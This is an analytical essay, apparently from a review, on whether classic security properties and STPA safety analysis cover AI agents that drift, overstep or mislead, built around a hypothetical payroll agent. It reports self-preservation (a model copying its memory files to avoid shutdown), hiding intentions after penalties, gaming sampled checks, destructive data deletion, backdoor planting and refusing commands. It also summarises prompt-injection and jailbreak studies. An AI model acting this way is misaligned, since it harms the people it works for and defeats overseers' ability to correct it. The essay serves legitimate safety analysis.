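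An employer vets a job candidate by checking their history and references, and perhaps by interviewing them once or twice. A company can test the payroll agent much more heavily, for example by running it through the same simulated month a thousand times. But the agent may behave differently if it recognizes the simulation, and its developer may have trained it on something close to the test.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls the insider analogy "precise" for an agent that has absorbed a subtly wrong version of its organization's goals. Such an agent looks loyal and passes its audits until it meets conditions the tests did not cover. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect it, but this is because the survey's definition only includes agents that behave correctly when tested. Testing can still expose problems in other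 agents, and the 2025 study found plenty of bad behavior in simulated workplaces.

**Deterrence.** Fear of prison or disgrace may keep a bookkeeper honest, but Kolt doubts that fines, imprisonment or a damaged reputation could deter software that doesn't value money, freedom or its good name. In *Deviant Machines*, the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compared theories of human crime with records of AI misbehavior. They found no equivalent of ordinary deterrence, in which fear of punishment prevents the act. One influential theory holds that social bonds keep people law-abiding, and of those bonds, only belief had any counterpart in an AI system.

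Penalizing a model during training may teach it something developers didn't intend. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which researchers penalized a model for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions and continued to misbehave. Some human offenders also respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping, although Lemieux and Abouzeid don't claim that the cause is the same.

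A company that dismisses a dishonest bookkeeper can hire someone with a different character. If it closes the payroll agent's account and starts a new agent on the same model with the same instructions, the replacement is in effect the same agent. Other companies may also use that model, so a flaw discovered at one could affect them all. Kolt adds that stopping an agent can be expensive when important work depends on it, and that some agents may resist. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make their own copies.

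Copying can also help the company, because when a developer corrects a model, the correction reaches every agent that runs on the new version. Kutasov and colleagues made such a correction on a small scale. Training a model on examples of good behavior in similar situations cut its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, but when the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to about 3%. An employer cannot correct one bookkeeper's character and copy the result to every branch office. For the payroll company, finding out whether the fault lies in the model, the instructions or the access therefore matters more than dismissing the agent, because a replacement will have the same fault if the company leaves its source unchanged.

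## The view that security needs more properties

Under the insider view, the agent is a new kind of suspect, but the triad stays the same. Other researchers want to add properties to the triad, arguing that three are too few if an agent can harm a company whose information stays confidential, accurate and available. Between August 2025 and September 2026, researchers published at least five longer lists for AI, all of them different.

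Anyone can propose a security property, so a list of them needs a rule for what to leave out. Donn Parker, who had studied more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse, proposed such a rule in 1995.

### Parker's test

Parker (1995), in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, repeated his earlier criticism that the triad is "dangerously oversimplified". He kept its three properties and added possession, authenticity and utility. Security writers now call these six properties the Parkerian hexad.

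For each of the six properties, Parker described a loss that "one and only one" of them covers. Anyone who agrees that security specialists ought to prevent that loss therefore has to accept the property. He derived all six losses from real cases.

| Property | The loss | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A saboteur removes a file's name from the computer's directories, so users can no longer find the file. | The file is unchanged, secret and still on the owner's computer. |
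| Utility | A routine job encrypts the only copy of valuable information, and an error destroys the key. | The owner still has the file, complete and correct, but can't read it. |
| Integrity | A software company rushes out an accounts program without its check for duplicate payments, and a client's accountant exploits the gap to embezzle. | The program is genuine, and the parts that are there work. |
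| Authenticity | A distributor prints an obscure publisher's book under a well-known publisher's name. | The text is complete and readable. |
| Confidentiality | A transmitter hidden in a cash machine broadcasts customers' PINs and balances. | The bank still has the data, and the data are correct. |
| Possession | Burglars steal every copy of a company's master files and demand a ransom. | Nobody has read or altered the files. |

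Two of these examples do not fit the test cleanly. Parker admits that the burglary delays availability, because the company has no files until it pays the ransom or recovers them by force. The transmitter also deprives the bank of exclusive possession of the balances.

Stolen laptops are a clearer example of losing possession alone, and they led Parker to the idea. The owner has a backup, and the thief may want only the hardware and never look at the files. In that case, nobody unauthorized has read, altered or blocked access to the data, but the thief still has a copy and might use it for extortion.

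Not all of the losses Parker describes require malice. An accident destroyed the encryption key, and haste caused the missing check, although an accountant later took advantage of it. His framework covers "accidental or intentional" losses, and he lists negligence by managers and users as a separate threat.

The test starts from a loss that people already regard as a security matter. It can therefore show that a list of security properties has a gap, but not whether an early payroll run is a security matter at all.

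### Integrity as good conduct

Parker took his definitions from *Webster's* dictionary, and two of them differ from ordinary usage in the field. He defines integrity as "a state of completeness, wholeness, soundness, and adherence to a code of conduct", which does not include correctness. He places correctness under authenticity, which he defines by "conformity to fact and reality" as well as genuineness.

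He in effect divides ISO's definition of integrity, "accuracy and completeness", between two properties. By his definitions, the payroll clerk causes a loss of integrity when she forgets the new hire and a loss of authenticity when she mistypes a salary.

The phrase about conduct is more interesting for agents. A clerk can follow a code of conduct, and an agent can at least act in accordance with one, whereas a salary table can do neither. Parker had people in mind, since his recommended safeguards for integrity include promoting codes of ethics "to achieve integrity of people".

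If the phrase applies to agents too, an agent that breaks the company's rules has lost integrity even when every record is correct. Defenders of the triad could then widen integrity in another way. This reading would be less vague than the broadest one, because a company can write down its code of conduct, but it would cover the early December payment only if the code mentioned pay dates. Parker also never showed that this part of his definition identifies a distinct loss. His integrity example depends on a missing piece of software, and he sets aside the ethical question raised by the relabelled book as a different subject.

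He wrote that more than six properties might become necessary as technology advanced, criminals became more inventive or people's idea of information security widened.

### Whether the additions collapse into the triad

The usual objection to the hexad is that the original three properties already cover each addition. ISO's definitions support this for two of the additions. ISO requires available information to be "usable" as well as accessible, and nobody can use an encrypted file without its key, so a separate property of utility seems unnecessary. The relabelled book gives a false publisher's name, which is inaccurate, so ISO's definition of integrity covers it.

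US federal law follows the same approach. Under *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, integrity "includes ensuring information nonrepudiation and authenticity". Nonrepudiation means people can't later deny what they sent or approved. Availability is defined as "timely and reliable access to and use of information", which already covers most of what utility would add.

Congress also once added a fourth property, authentication, to the triad in a 2002 definition in the U.S. Code. According to the Code's notes, Congress repealed that part of the law in December 2014, and the current definition lists only the original three properties.

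Current U.S. law can treat misconduct as a security incident without adding a fourth property. The U.S. Code defines an incident as an event that endangers one of the three properties without lawful authority, or one that violates "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". If a federal agency's AI agent breaks an acceptable use policy, that is an incident even if every record stays secret, correct and available. However, someone still has to write a policy that prohibits the conduct.

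Possession is the hardest of Parker's additions to fit under confidentiality, integrity or availability. He gives the example of software piracy. The company already sells the program to strangers, so a pirated copy usually reveals no secret. The original still works and nobody has altered it, but the company has lost control over who uses the program.

An agent could cause a loss of possession without an attacker. Suppose the payroll agent copies the salary table to an outside storage service because its calculations run faster there. The agent encrypts the copy, so the service can't read it, and leaves the original unchanged. But the company no longer knows everywhere its salary data is stored, and it can't delete the copy because it doesn't know the copy exists.

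In *Possession*, a master's thesis from Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, Otto (2025) finds that no widely accepted security framework includes the property and argues for adding it. Otto wants organizations to track who controls each asset. An organization that tracked its encryption keys, for instance, could revoke a key as soon as the wrong person held it. Otto acknowledges that tracking costs money, can intrude on employees' privacy and sets off false alarms when people change devices for good reasons, but considers most of these drawbacks worth accepting.

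Parker grouped the six properties into three pairs: availability with utility, integrity with authenticity, and confidentiality with possession. He conceded that confidentiality and possession are only partly independent, because every loss of confidentiality is also a loss of exclusive possession.

He defended the longer list mostly on practical grounds. He thought people who work from six properties notice more threats and choose better safeguards. A company that worries about availability may check that it has backups but not that anyone has the key to decrypt them. His list of threats includes misrepresenting information and failing to use it as required, which a list of modification, destruction, disclosure and use could easily miss.

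So the disagreement depends partly on whether the list of properties is meant as a definition or a checklist. A definition should be short, so a property that repeats another makes it worse. Repetition does little harm in a checklist and may remind someone to look for the key.

### Five lists for AI

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, August 2025) added trust and autonomy to the triad. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, December 2025) added accountability as part of MAAIS, a seven-layer framework for protecting agents.

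In February, Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) proposed the 4C framework in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*. It has four layers modelled on human society instead of a list of properties. Kim and colleagues added contextual security in March. In September, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* added six properties to the triad, the most of any of the five.

For harms without an attacker, the important difference is whether a definition assumes that somebody is trying to cause trouble.

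| Source | Addition | Key definition | Presupposes an adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aydin | Trust | "justified confidence in AI-generated knowledge claims when facing adversarial manipulation" | Yes |
| | Autonomy | people "maintain independent judgment when interacting with AI systems" | No |
| Arora and Hastings | Accountability | organizations can "identify who is responsible for the AI Agent's decisions and outcomes" | No |
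| Abuadbba and colleagues | Core | "how an agent runs and what it can access" | No, but its main examples are attacks |
| | Connection | "how agents communicate, coordinate and influence one another" | No |
| | Cognition | "how beliefs, goals, and plans are formed and updated" | No |
| | Compliance | behavior stays "within ethical, legal, and institutional boundaries" | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Contextual security | actions stay "aligned with user intent and free from adversarial manipulation" | In part |
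| *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* | Goal integrity | the agent pursues its authorized objective "without adversarial redirection" | Yes |
| | State and knowledge integrity | memory and observations are "protected against unauthorized modification" | Not explicitly |
| | Action and authorization integrity | actions "comply with delegated authority and applicable security policies" | No |
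| | Interaction and trust integrity | the agent interprets instructions "according to their provenance and authority" | No |
| | Oversight and accountability | important decisions and actions "remain observable and attributable" | No |
| | Physical safety | actions "should not cause injury, damage, or unsafe operating conditions" | No |

Most of the added properties could apply to the payroll agent's ordinary work. Action and authorization integrity covers the early December payment, because the company had never authorized the agent to choose the pay date. Oversight and accountability also requires supervisors to keep the information and authority they need to stop unsafe behavior. The payroll manager can no longer follow the agent's scripts, and so lacks that information despite still having the authority.

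Aydin's definition of trust covers only cases that involve an adversary, but the problem that motivates it is broader. In the leading example, a model invents a citation when someone presses it for a complete answer. An honest employee in a hurry could press it in the same way.

Aydin tested seven kinds of model in 12,180 trials. When an attacker planted false claims in the material, the median model adopted them in 56% of trials. A simple instruction may not be enough to protect trust, because prompts that told models to verify what they read did not reliably help and, in the worst case, raised the error rate by 135%.

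Autonomy is about the people who use the system. The payroll manager loses it if she approves whatever the agent suggests because its suggestions are usually right. To support adding autonomy, Aydin cites a study of 151 people in which a three-minute lesson on thinking first and always verifying improved their security decisions by about eight percentage points. The study is evidence that people can learn to be more careful, but it doesn't help a company recognize an agent that is weakening its manager's judgment.

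**Accountability.** Arora and Hastings worry about mistakes as well as attacks, and give the example of an assistant that handles someone's finances and makes an unintended payment. But they evaluated their framework only by matching its layers to twelve tactics in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The layer for accountability and trustworthiness matched one tactic, the attacker's final damage to the system. This evaluation can't show whether the framework would help after a mistake, because it covers only attackers' tactics.

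Kim and colleagues trace **contextual security** to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of a setting determine who may receive information. A driver's sick note, for instance, may go to the personnel department but not to other drivers. Contextual security extends this idea to everything in an agent's context, such as instructions, tool descriptions and documents it has looked up. Someone has to decide which of these the agent may act on and which take priority.

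That could help with the early payment. The agent paid early because it noticed the holidays, and the company could rule that the holiday calendar must not influence the pay date. But Kim and colleagues describe the aim as preventing attacks that manipulate the context, and in their scheme unintended actions such as the early payment already fall under integrity. They also report a criticism that many systems inspired by contextual integrity oversimplify the norms involved.

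The 4C framework, from Abuadbba and colleagues, goes furthest toward covering harms without an attacker. They want security to protect what they call behavioral integrity, and they point out that an agent can cause harm using only authorized tools if its beliefs drift or its goals go wrong. In one of their examples, an agent that responds to security incidents starts aiming to close the ticket instead of resolving the incident.

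The four layers overlap, though. Abuadbba and colleagues classify two incidents from July 2025 in which coding agents reportedly destroyed data. They place Replit's agent, which deleted a production database, under Cognition, and Google's Gemini CLI, which deleted a user's files, under Compliance. Both placements are defensible, because the layers sort failures by cause and by the missing safeguard. Under Parker's test, which sorts failures by what the victim lost, both incidents are losses of availability. Abuadbba and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and say it still needs metrics, benchmarks and tools.

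### The attacker in goal integrity

Goal integrity looks like the most relevant addition for an agent that drifts, but *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* defines it as freedom from "adversarial redirection". That definition excludes the payroll agent that gradually stopped correcting underpayments, because nobody redirected it. The paper similarly counts deceptive misalignment as an attack only when an adversary induced it, someone deliberately implanted it, or it is "exploitable as a security failure", and it excludes general alignment failures.

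The word "exploitable" could let many of them back in. Suppose a depot manager notices that the agent no longer corrects small underpayments. He could start cutting a few minutes from the drivers' recorded hours each week, knowing that nobody will correct the difference. The agent's drift is then exploitable, even if he never takes advantage of it.

Two of the paper's five researchers, Alsharif Abuadbba and Surya Nepal, had also worked on the 4C framework, which seven months earlier had included harms without an attacker. The later paper probably differs because it is a survey of threats and attack experiments. If it had counted every misguided agent as a security threat, it would have had to cover most of the research on AI alignment.

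That is a good reason to limit a survey, but it makes goal integrity an odd property. If two agents have the same wrong goal, but an attacker caused only one of the errors, only that agent has lost goal integrity. Availability doesn't depend on the cause. A server that has stopped working is unavailable whether a saboteur or a flood stopped it. If ISO had defined availability as freedom from adversarial interruption, the flooded server would still count as available.

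### Two additions under Parker's test

**Accountability.** Suppose the payroll agent pays a departing supervisor $6,000 for unused leave. Company policy lets the agent either pay for unused leave or let it lapse. The amount is right, the payment is in the ledger, and the log shows what the agent did and when. An auditor later asks who is responsible for the decision. The payroll manager says that the finance department bought the agent, and the finance department says that the payroll manager runs it. The auditor refuses to sign off, and the company has to pay for a second audit.

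None of Parker's six properties covers this loss, because the information is secret, correct, complete and usable, and the company still has it. Nonrepudiation doesn't cover it either, because nobody denies what the agent did. The company had not appointed a responsible person, so even a perfect log would have had no name to record, and a defender of the triad can't call the log incomplete for lacking one. Accountability is the only property that covers the loss. It passes the test if people accept a failed audit as a security matter, though some would call it bad management.

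**Goal integrity.** Suppose the company gives the payroll agent $20,000 a month for salary advances. The agent may approve any eligible employee, and its goal is to help those who need the money most. The contractor who set up the agent has a brother on the day shift, and secretly trained the model to favor day-shift applicants. Every advance goes to an eligible person in the right amount, but the money runs out before anyone on the night shift gets any.

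The agent has lost goal integrity by the published definition, because an adversary has redirected it. But the contractor also tampered with the model, which is part of the company's information, so ordinary integrity covers the loss too. If he had hidden the instruction in a timesheet instead, the agent would have obeyed someone with no right to give it orders, which would be a loss of interaction and trust integrity.

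An attacker usually has to alter or forge something to redirect an agent, so an attack that violates goal integrity usually also violates another security property. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* classifies goal hijacking as a violation of goal integrity alone, which would support adding goal integrity as a separate property. But that classification leaves out the tampering that made the hijacking possible.

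The agent could have acquired the same preference by accident, without the contractor. Its training might have rewarded detailed applications, which day-shift employees have more time to write, although night-shift employees are just as short of money. In that case, nobody would have tampered with the model or given the agent a false instruction. Each advance would be within the agent's authority, the records would be complete, and the manager could see what the agent does and switch it off.

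No other property on the lists of individual properties clearly covers this version. Goal integrity would cover it, and would pass Parker's test, if it were defined without regard to cause. But the published definition includes the phrase "without adversarial redirection", which excludes this version because there was no adversary. The phrase removes the cases where the property would add the most.

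If the phrase were deleted, the company would have to say what it meant by "need the money most" clearly enough for someone to tell whether the agent still pursued that goal. Otherwise goal integrity would be as vague as the broadest reading of integrity.

### Which threats researchers have tested

A property is more useful if researchers have tried to measure it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* reviews 66 studies of agent security from 2022 to 2026 and sorts the threats into 32 families. It then looks closely at 22 studies that carried out at least one attack on an agent and published some of their material, such as code or attack prompts.

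Those 22 studies concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), false entries in an agent's memory, and attacks through tools. Sixteen tested a single agent and six tested several agents together. Only seven tested a defense. The researchers also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of which test single agents. Most of these come from the same studies, so they add little independent evidence.

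Human oversight, governance and attacks whose effects last across sessions received less attention. Oversight is the property that matters most when an agent misleads its overseers or erodes the company's control, so the payroll company would have little evidence to draw on in those cases. The researchers caution that these gaps describe only the studies they selected, not the whole field.

Because a study had to include an attack to be among the 22, the gaps and totals also can't show how often agents go wrong on their own. The study closest to goal drift is AgentLAB, which includes "objective drifting" among its five families of attack. It has 644 attack cases and follows agents through long interactions, but an attacker causes the drift. It can therefore help show how easily an attacker can make an agent drift, but not how far agents drift without one.

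The studies also measure success in different ways. AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email and banking, checks whether the agent has carried out the attacker's task. In one experiment on AiTM, an attack on messages between agents, success means that the agents change their answers to multiple-choice questions, and nothing outside the conversation has to happen. A 50% success rate would therefore mean different things in the two studies.

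The researchers recommend reporting separately whether an attack changes what the model writes, changes the agent's goal or chosen action, or causes a verified change in the outside world. These distinctions would also be useful when there is no attacker. A payroll agent might write about paying early without deciding to do it, or decide to do it and be stopped before the money leaves the account.

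One comparison in the review supports the case for separate properties. AiTM's attacks were especially effective against agents arranged in a chain, where each passes its work to the next. In MAMA, a benchmark that measures whether one agent can extract personal data from another, chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked least. The experiments differed in how much the attacker controlled and how the agents communicated, so we can't conclude from them that chains protect confidentiality but weaken goal integrity. Still, a company that tested its agents only for leaks might choose a chain without learning how easily someone could redirect it.

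## The view that these are safety problems

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long dealt with systems that do harm without an attacker, and they call this work safety. Some researchers put misguided AI agents in the same category. On this view, the triad doesn't need to cover agents that drift, overstep or mislead, because the field of safety is responsible for them.

Whether a problem is labelled safety or security affects who works on it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a US National Science Foundation program on safe AI systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries. The Food and Drug Administration already required medical device manufacturers to manage safety risks, but it had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity too. The payroll company could have the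 opposite gap if its security department decides that goal drift is a safety problem and there is no safety department to look for it.

Researchers also disagree about the boundary between AI safety and AI security. According to Qi and colleagues, some treat security problems as part of safety, and others do the reverse. Chinese and Russian use a single word for "safety" and "security".

### Three ways to draw the line

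In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "causing unintended harmful outcomes", and AI security as its ability to withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" and so preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. They class misaligned objectives and power-seeking as safety problems, so the payroll agent's drift and its early December payment would be safety problems too.

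Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. The checksum catches accidental errors but not tampering by Eve, an eavesdropper who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

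An agent that misleads its overseers is hard to classify as either a safety problem or a security problem. If the payroll agent reports that it has matched every payment because it miscounted, the false report is like noise. But if it takes care only over the records that the manager samples each month, it defeats the check much as Eve would, even though nobody outside the company has done anything. Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders as adversaries, but the company would have to decide whether software can be malicious before calling the agent one.

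Qi and colleagues use two criteria to distinguish safety from security. The first is what needs protecting. Safety prevents a system from harming the world around it, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. The second is the threat model, or whether the analyst assumes an adversary. Their typical safety problems include honesty and "controllable autonomy", the ability to keep control of an agent as it acts more independently. They list the triad under security.

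By the first criterion, a false report is a safety problem if it leaves drivers unpaid, because the drivers are outside the system. But the manager's monthly check is arguably part of the system, and the agent has disabled it. Qi and colleagues make a similar argument about jailbreaks. They say that a chatbot's guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it can count as a security failure even if little harm follows. They are answering critics who say that a tricked chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. An agent inside the system that fools its overseer has also broken a guardrail.

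Because their threat models differ, safety work usually tries to reduce the average loss over the situations a system is likely to encounter, while security work tries to reduce the worst loss an adversary could cause. As Qi and colleagues point out, a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the trigger.

Suppose 20 of October's 400 wages are wrong, and the manager checks 20 wages at random. If the errors are also random, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and about a 96% chance over three such months. If the agent can predict which 20 she will check and gets those right, she will find none, however many months she continues. She has to keep her choice secret until the agent has finished, as Alice keeps her key secret, and that remedy comes from security. A company that treats this behavior as a safety problem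 and uses only the methods meant for accidents will therefore choose the wrong check.

*On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (Burns, McDermid and Dobson, 1992) distinguishes safety failures, which harm people directly, from security failures, which enable someone else to harm them. Suppose again that the agent has matched only half the payments but reports that it has matched them all. If the other half includes nine wage payments that bounced, nine people go unpaid without anyone else acting against them, so the report is a safety failure. If it includes money that a clerk has diverted to a friend, the report protects the clerk, so it is a security failure. The agent did the same thing in both cases, and the manager can't tell which kind of failure occurred until she has matched the other half herself.

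### Setting intent aside

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, start from the shared aim of safety and security professionals, which is to prevent losses. Analysts using their security method, STPA-Sec, look beyond the threat to "the broader system structure" that allowed a system to become vulnerable. STPA-Sec extends STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a safety engineering method for tracing losses to inadequate control, whatever the cause.

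The cause of a harm may not matter. The Stuxnet worm, for example, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed. A mechanical speed limit would protect a centrifuge from spinning too fast whether the command came from a worm, a faulty program or a confused operator.

STPA also allows for harm when nothing has broken. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of how different fields approach critical systems, distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability concerns whether a system delivers the service it is supposed to, and safety concerns whether anyone gets hurt or anything gets damaged. A perfectly reliable system can be unsafe if its requirements are wrong. If the payroll company tells its agent to keep correction runs to a minimum but forgets to add that everyone must still get the right pay, the agent can follow its instructions exactly and leave drivers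 underpaid.

### STPA for an agent that deletes records

Suppose the company lets the payroll agent delete old records from its database. The company wants to remove only the records of people who left more than seven years ago.

The analysis begins with **losses**, the outcomes that the company will not accept. The two losses here are that someone doesn't receive money they are owed, and that the company pays a fine for keeping personal data too long. Neither is defined in terms of the agent or the database.

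The next step is to identify the **hazards**, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One hazard is that a record the company still needs is gone and nobody can restore it. Another is that an expired record is still in the database. Rushby explains the reason for this step with air traffic control, which can't make pilots alert but can try to keep planes from getting closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Similarly, the payroll company can't control whether a driver disputes a month's pay, but it can keep the record that would settle the dispute.

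The analysts then draw the **control structure**, which shows who or what controls what. Commands go down the structure and feedback comes back up. The manager controls the agent through instructions and the power to suspend it, and the agent controls the database through delete commands. The database returns the number of records deleted, and the agent sends the manager a monthly summary. Each controller also has a **process model**, which is its picture of the thing it controls, so the manager's process model is what she believes about the agent.

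For each command, the analysts look for four types of **unsafe control actions**. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) suspect that those involving timing and duration will be especially hard to prevent when people control AI, because people and AI operate at different speeds.

| Type | The agent's delete command | The manager's suspend command |
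|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent keeps the record of a driver who left eight years ago. | The manager lets the agent continue while it deletes current records. |
| Given when it does harm | The agent deletes the record of a driver who left eight years ago but has since come back. | She suspends the agent on the day before a batch of records expires. |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes a record before the correction of an old underpayment has gone through. | She suspends the agent after the last good backup is gone. |
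| Wrong duration | A bulk deletion continues past the expired records into the current ones. | She lets the agent restart before anyone has found the fault. |

The last step is to work out **causal scenarios**, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The agent might delete the returning driver's record for several reasons:

- The personnel department entered the new start date in a table that the agent doesn't read.
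- The agent has drifted into treating a smaller database as the goal and no longer checks whether people have come back.
- A colleague with a grudge has erased the new start date.

STPA-Sec is the same for safety and security until this stage, when it adds deliberate causes, such as the colleague. One safeguard also covers all three scenarios. The database could hide a deleted record for 90 days before erasing it. That leaves time to restore the record, since a driver who misses a payday will complain long before then.

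Some safeguards work only against certain causes. A program that blocks the deletion of any record with a recent start date would stop the drifting agent but not the colleague, who has erased the date. The company can ignore intent while it lists losses and hazards, but it has to consider intent when it judges how strong a safeguard needs to be.

Rushby describes how a program that monitors a nuclear reactor can start by marking every reading as dangerous, then clear each one as it checks it. If the program stalls halfway, the plant may shut down unnecessarily, but it won't keep running when it should have stopped. The company could apply the same principle by treating every record as needed until a check shows that it has expired.

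The analysts also have to explain why the manager might fail to suspend the agent. The monthly summary may give the number of deleted records but not the names. The agent may have told her that it checked each record when it didn't. Or she may know what is happening but have no other way to pay people on Friday. The analysis therefore includes both a false report and a loss of practical control, without requiring the analysts to decide which property of information they violate.

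The four types can also reveal problems that the triad would not bring to mind. Anyone who applied them to the agent's payment command would have to ask what happens if wages go out too early, as they did in December.

### Where control breaks down

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to classify the ways people can lose control of a system that contains AI. They considered a simple case of human controllers overseeing a system already in operation, and sorted the causes by the part of the control loop where they occur.

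| Part of the loop | What can go wrong | At the payroll company |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm: how the controller chooses what to do | The rules are missing or out of date, or the controller is too slow or too dependent on the AI to act. | The manager sees a problem but can't pay anyone without the agent. |
| Process model: what the controller believes | The controller is wrong about the AI's goals or abilities, or doesn't notice a change in them. | The manager still thinks that the agent's aim is to pay everyone correctly. |
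| Controlled process: the system that includes the AI | The AI has other goals, ranks its goals differently or disregards commands. | The agent pays December's wages early. |
| Actuators and sensors: the channels for commands and feedback | Commands or feedback are late, wrong or missing. | The agent's report omits nine payments that bounced. |

Each of the four harms fits somewhere in this scheme, though the places overlap. A false report, for example, is bad feedback, but it originates in the controlled process and does its damage by giving the manager a wrong process model. Barrett and colleagues list deception as a factor in both the controlled process and the process model, and they stress that most scenarios involve more than one part.

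To try out the scheme, they imagined an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag plans for a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Human controllers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the agent's flags with information from other sources. In one scenario, the agent predicts which chats they will sample and follows the rules only for those. In another, it alters a conversation so that its decision looks correct. The triad clearly covers the second scenario, because the agent tampers with a record, but in the first the agent doesn't have to tamper with anything.

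In a third scenario, the controllers choose terms that should trigger a flag, but the agent finds better signs of a plot and uses those instead. The controllers notice that it has skipped some of their terms and order it to comply, which makes them more likely to miss a bomb. STPA assesses actions by the losses they lead to, so the agent's disobedience was the safer course. A principal who wants to be obeyed even when the agent knows better would have to list losing authority over the agent as a separate loss.

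Barrett and colleagues report that most writers treat loss of control as a dangerous state that may lead to harm, while Francesca Gomez regards it as a harm in itself. The first view would make loss of control a hazard in STPA. A payroll company that agreed with Gomez would already count its dependence on the agent's scripts as a loss, even if every payment had been right for two years.

The intelligence example shows that the scheme can organize an analysis, and Barrett and colleagues found it easy to apply. But they applied it themselves, to an invented case, and did not compare it with other methods. They also left out people who deliberately subvert control and systems with several interacting agents. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) provides better evidence for STPA itself. It examined a scenario in which a coding agent plants backdoors in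 software. According to Barrett and colleagues, Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

### Turning hazards into rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns the results of an STPA-style analysis into rules that a separate program could enforce, whereas a list of hazards alone doesn't stop an agent from doing anything.

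Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes, with tools to list events, change an event and send an email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent correctly moves the meeting but, without any attacker being involved, mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected, both the user and the other participants. They ask what each group values and treat every value as something that could be lost. The user values privacy, which an email could violate, and the other participants value timely news of changes, which could reach them too late. They derive two requirements from these losses. Emails must leave out private information unless the user has authorized it, and the agent must promptly tell the other participants about any change.

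A model might interpret such requirements differently from one day to the next, so Doshi and colleagues restate them in terms a program can check. Under their rules, event details are private from everyone who isn't attending, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every participant. The privacy rules limit where information can flow, and the notification rule fixes the order of the agent's actions.

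The program that enforces the rules blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and refers uncertain ones to the user. Doshi and colleagues want to keep referrals few, because people who get too many requests for confirmation stop reading them. The company could block the payroll agent from deleting any record that has no backup, require it to notify the personnel department after each deletion, let it delete up to ten expired records a day without asking, and refer all other deletions to the manager.

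The program must run independently of the agent and check each tool call before it happens, so that the agent can't skip the check. It also needs information on which data is private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools supply this in labels, through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A company would then have to trust the labels, which is easier for tools it built itself than for tools from an open market.

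Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the calendar agent, written in a language called Alloy. Alloy's analyzer searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants, which shows that the rules are consistent with useful work, but only in the model. The researchers had yet to build the program that would intercept a real agent's tool calls, and there are formal limits to what any such program can enforce.

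### Objections and replies

The main weakness of STPA is that someone has to name the losses first. An analyst who asks what happens if wages go out early will see no problem unless a cash shortage is on the list. The triad at least gives every organization the same three losses to start with.

Defenders can answer that a company will find it easier to agree on a few unacceptable outcomes than to foresee every mistake an agent might make. Doshi and colleagues' method also makes omissions less likely, because it covers everyone affected. The drivers could add underpayment to the list even if the finance department had not thought of it. But the analysts then decide which losses are important enough to address, so they could still leave the drivers out.

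No one can show that an analysis is complete, either. Barrett and colleagues concede that they know of no technique, including STPA, that is guaranteed to find every hazard. The Alloy analyzer searches exhaustively, but only for the hazards and tools that someone has put in the model. STPA makes gaps easier to spot, since a reviewer can trace every scenario back to a hazard and a loss and ask what is missing. This objection doesn't apply to the triad, but only because the triad offers no method for finding causes.

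A deeper problem is that control loops were designed for things like brakes and valves, which have no aims of their own. In the deletion example, the agent is the database's controller, and the analysis works best if the agent is trying to keep the right records. If it has a different aim, better feedback won't help and may make it more effective at the wrong task. The manager's control over the agent is just as uncertain. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an AI might have a model of its human controller and refuse a command by claiming that the person who gave it is an imposter.

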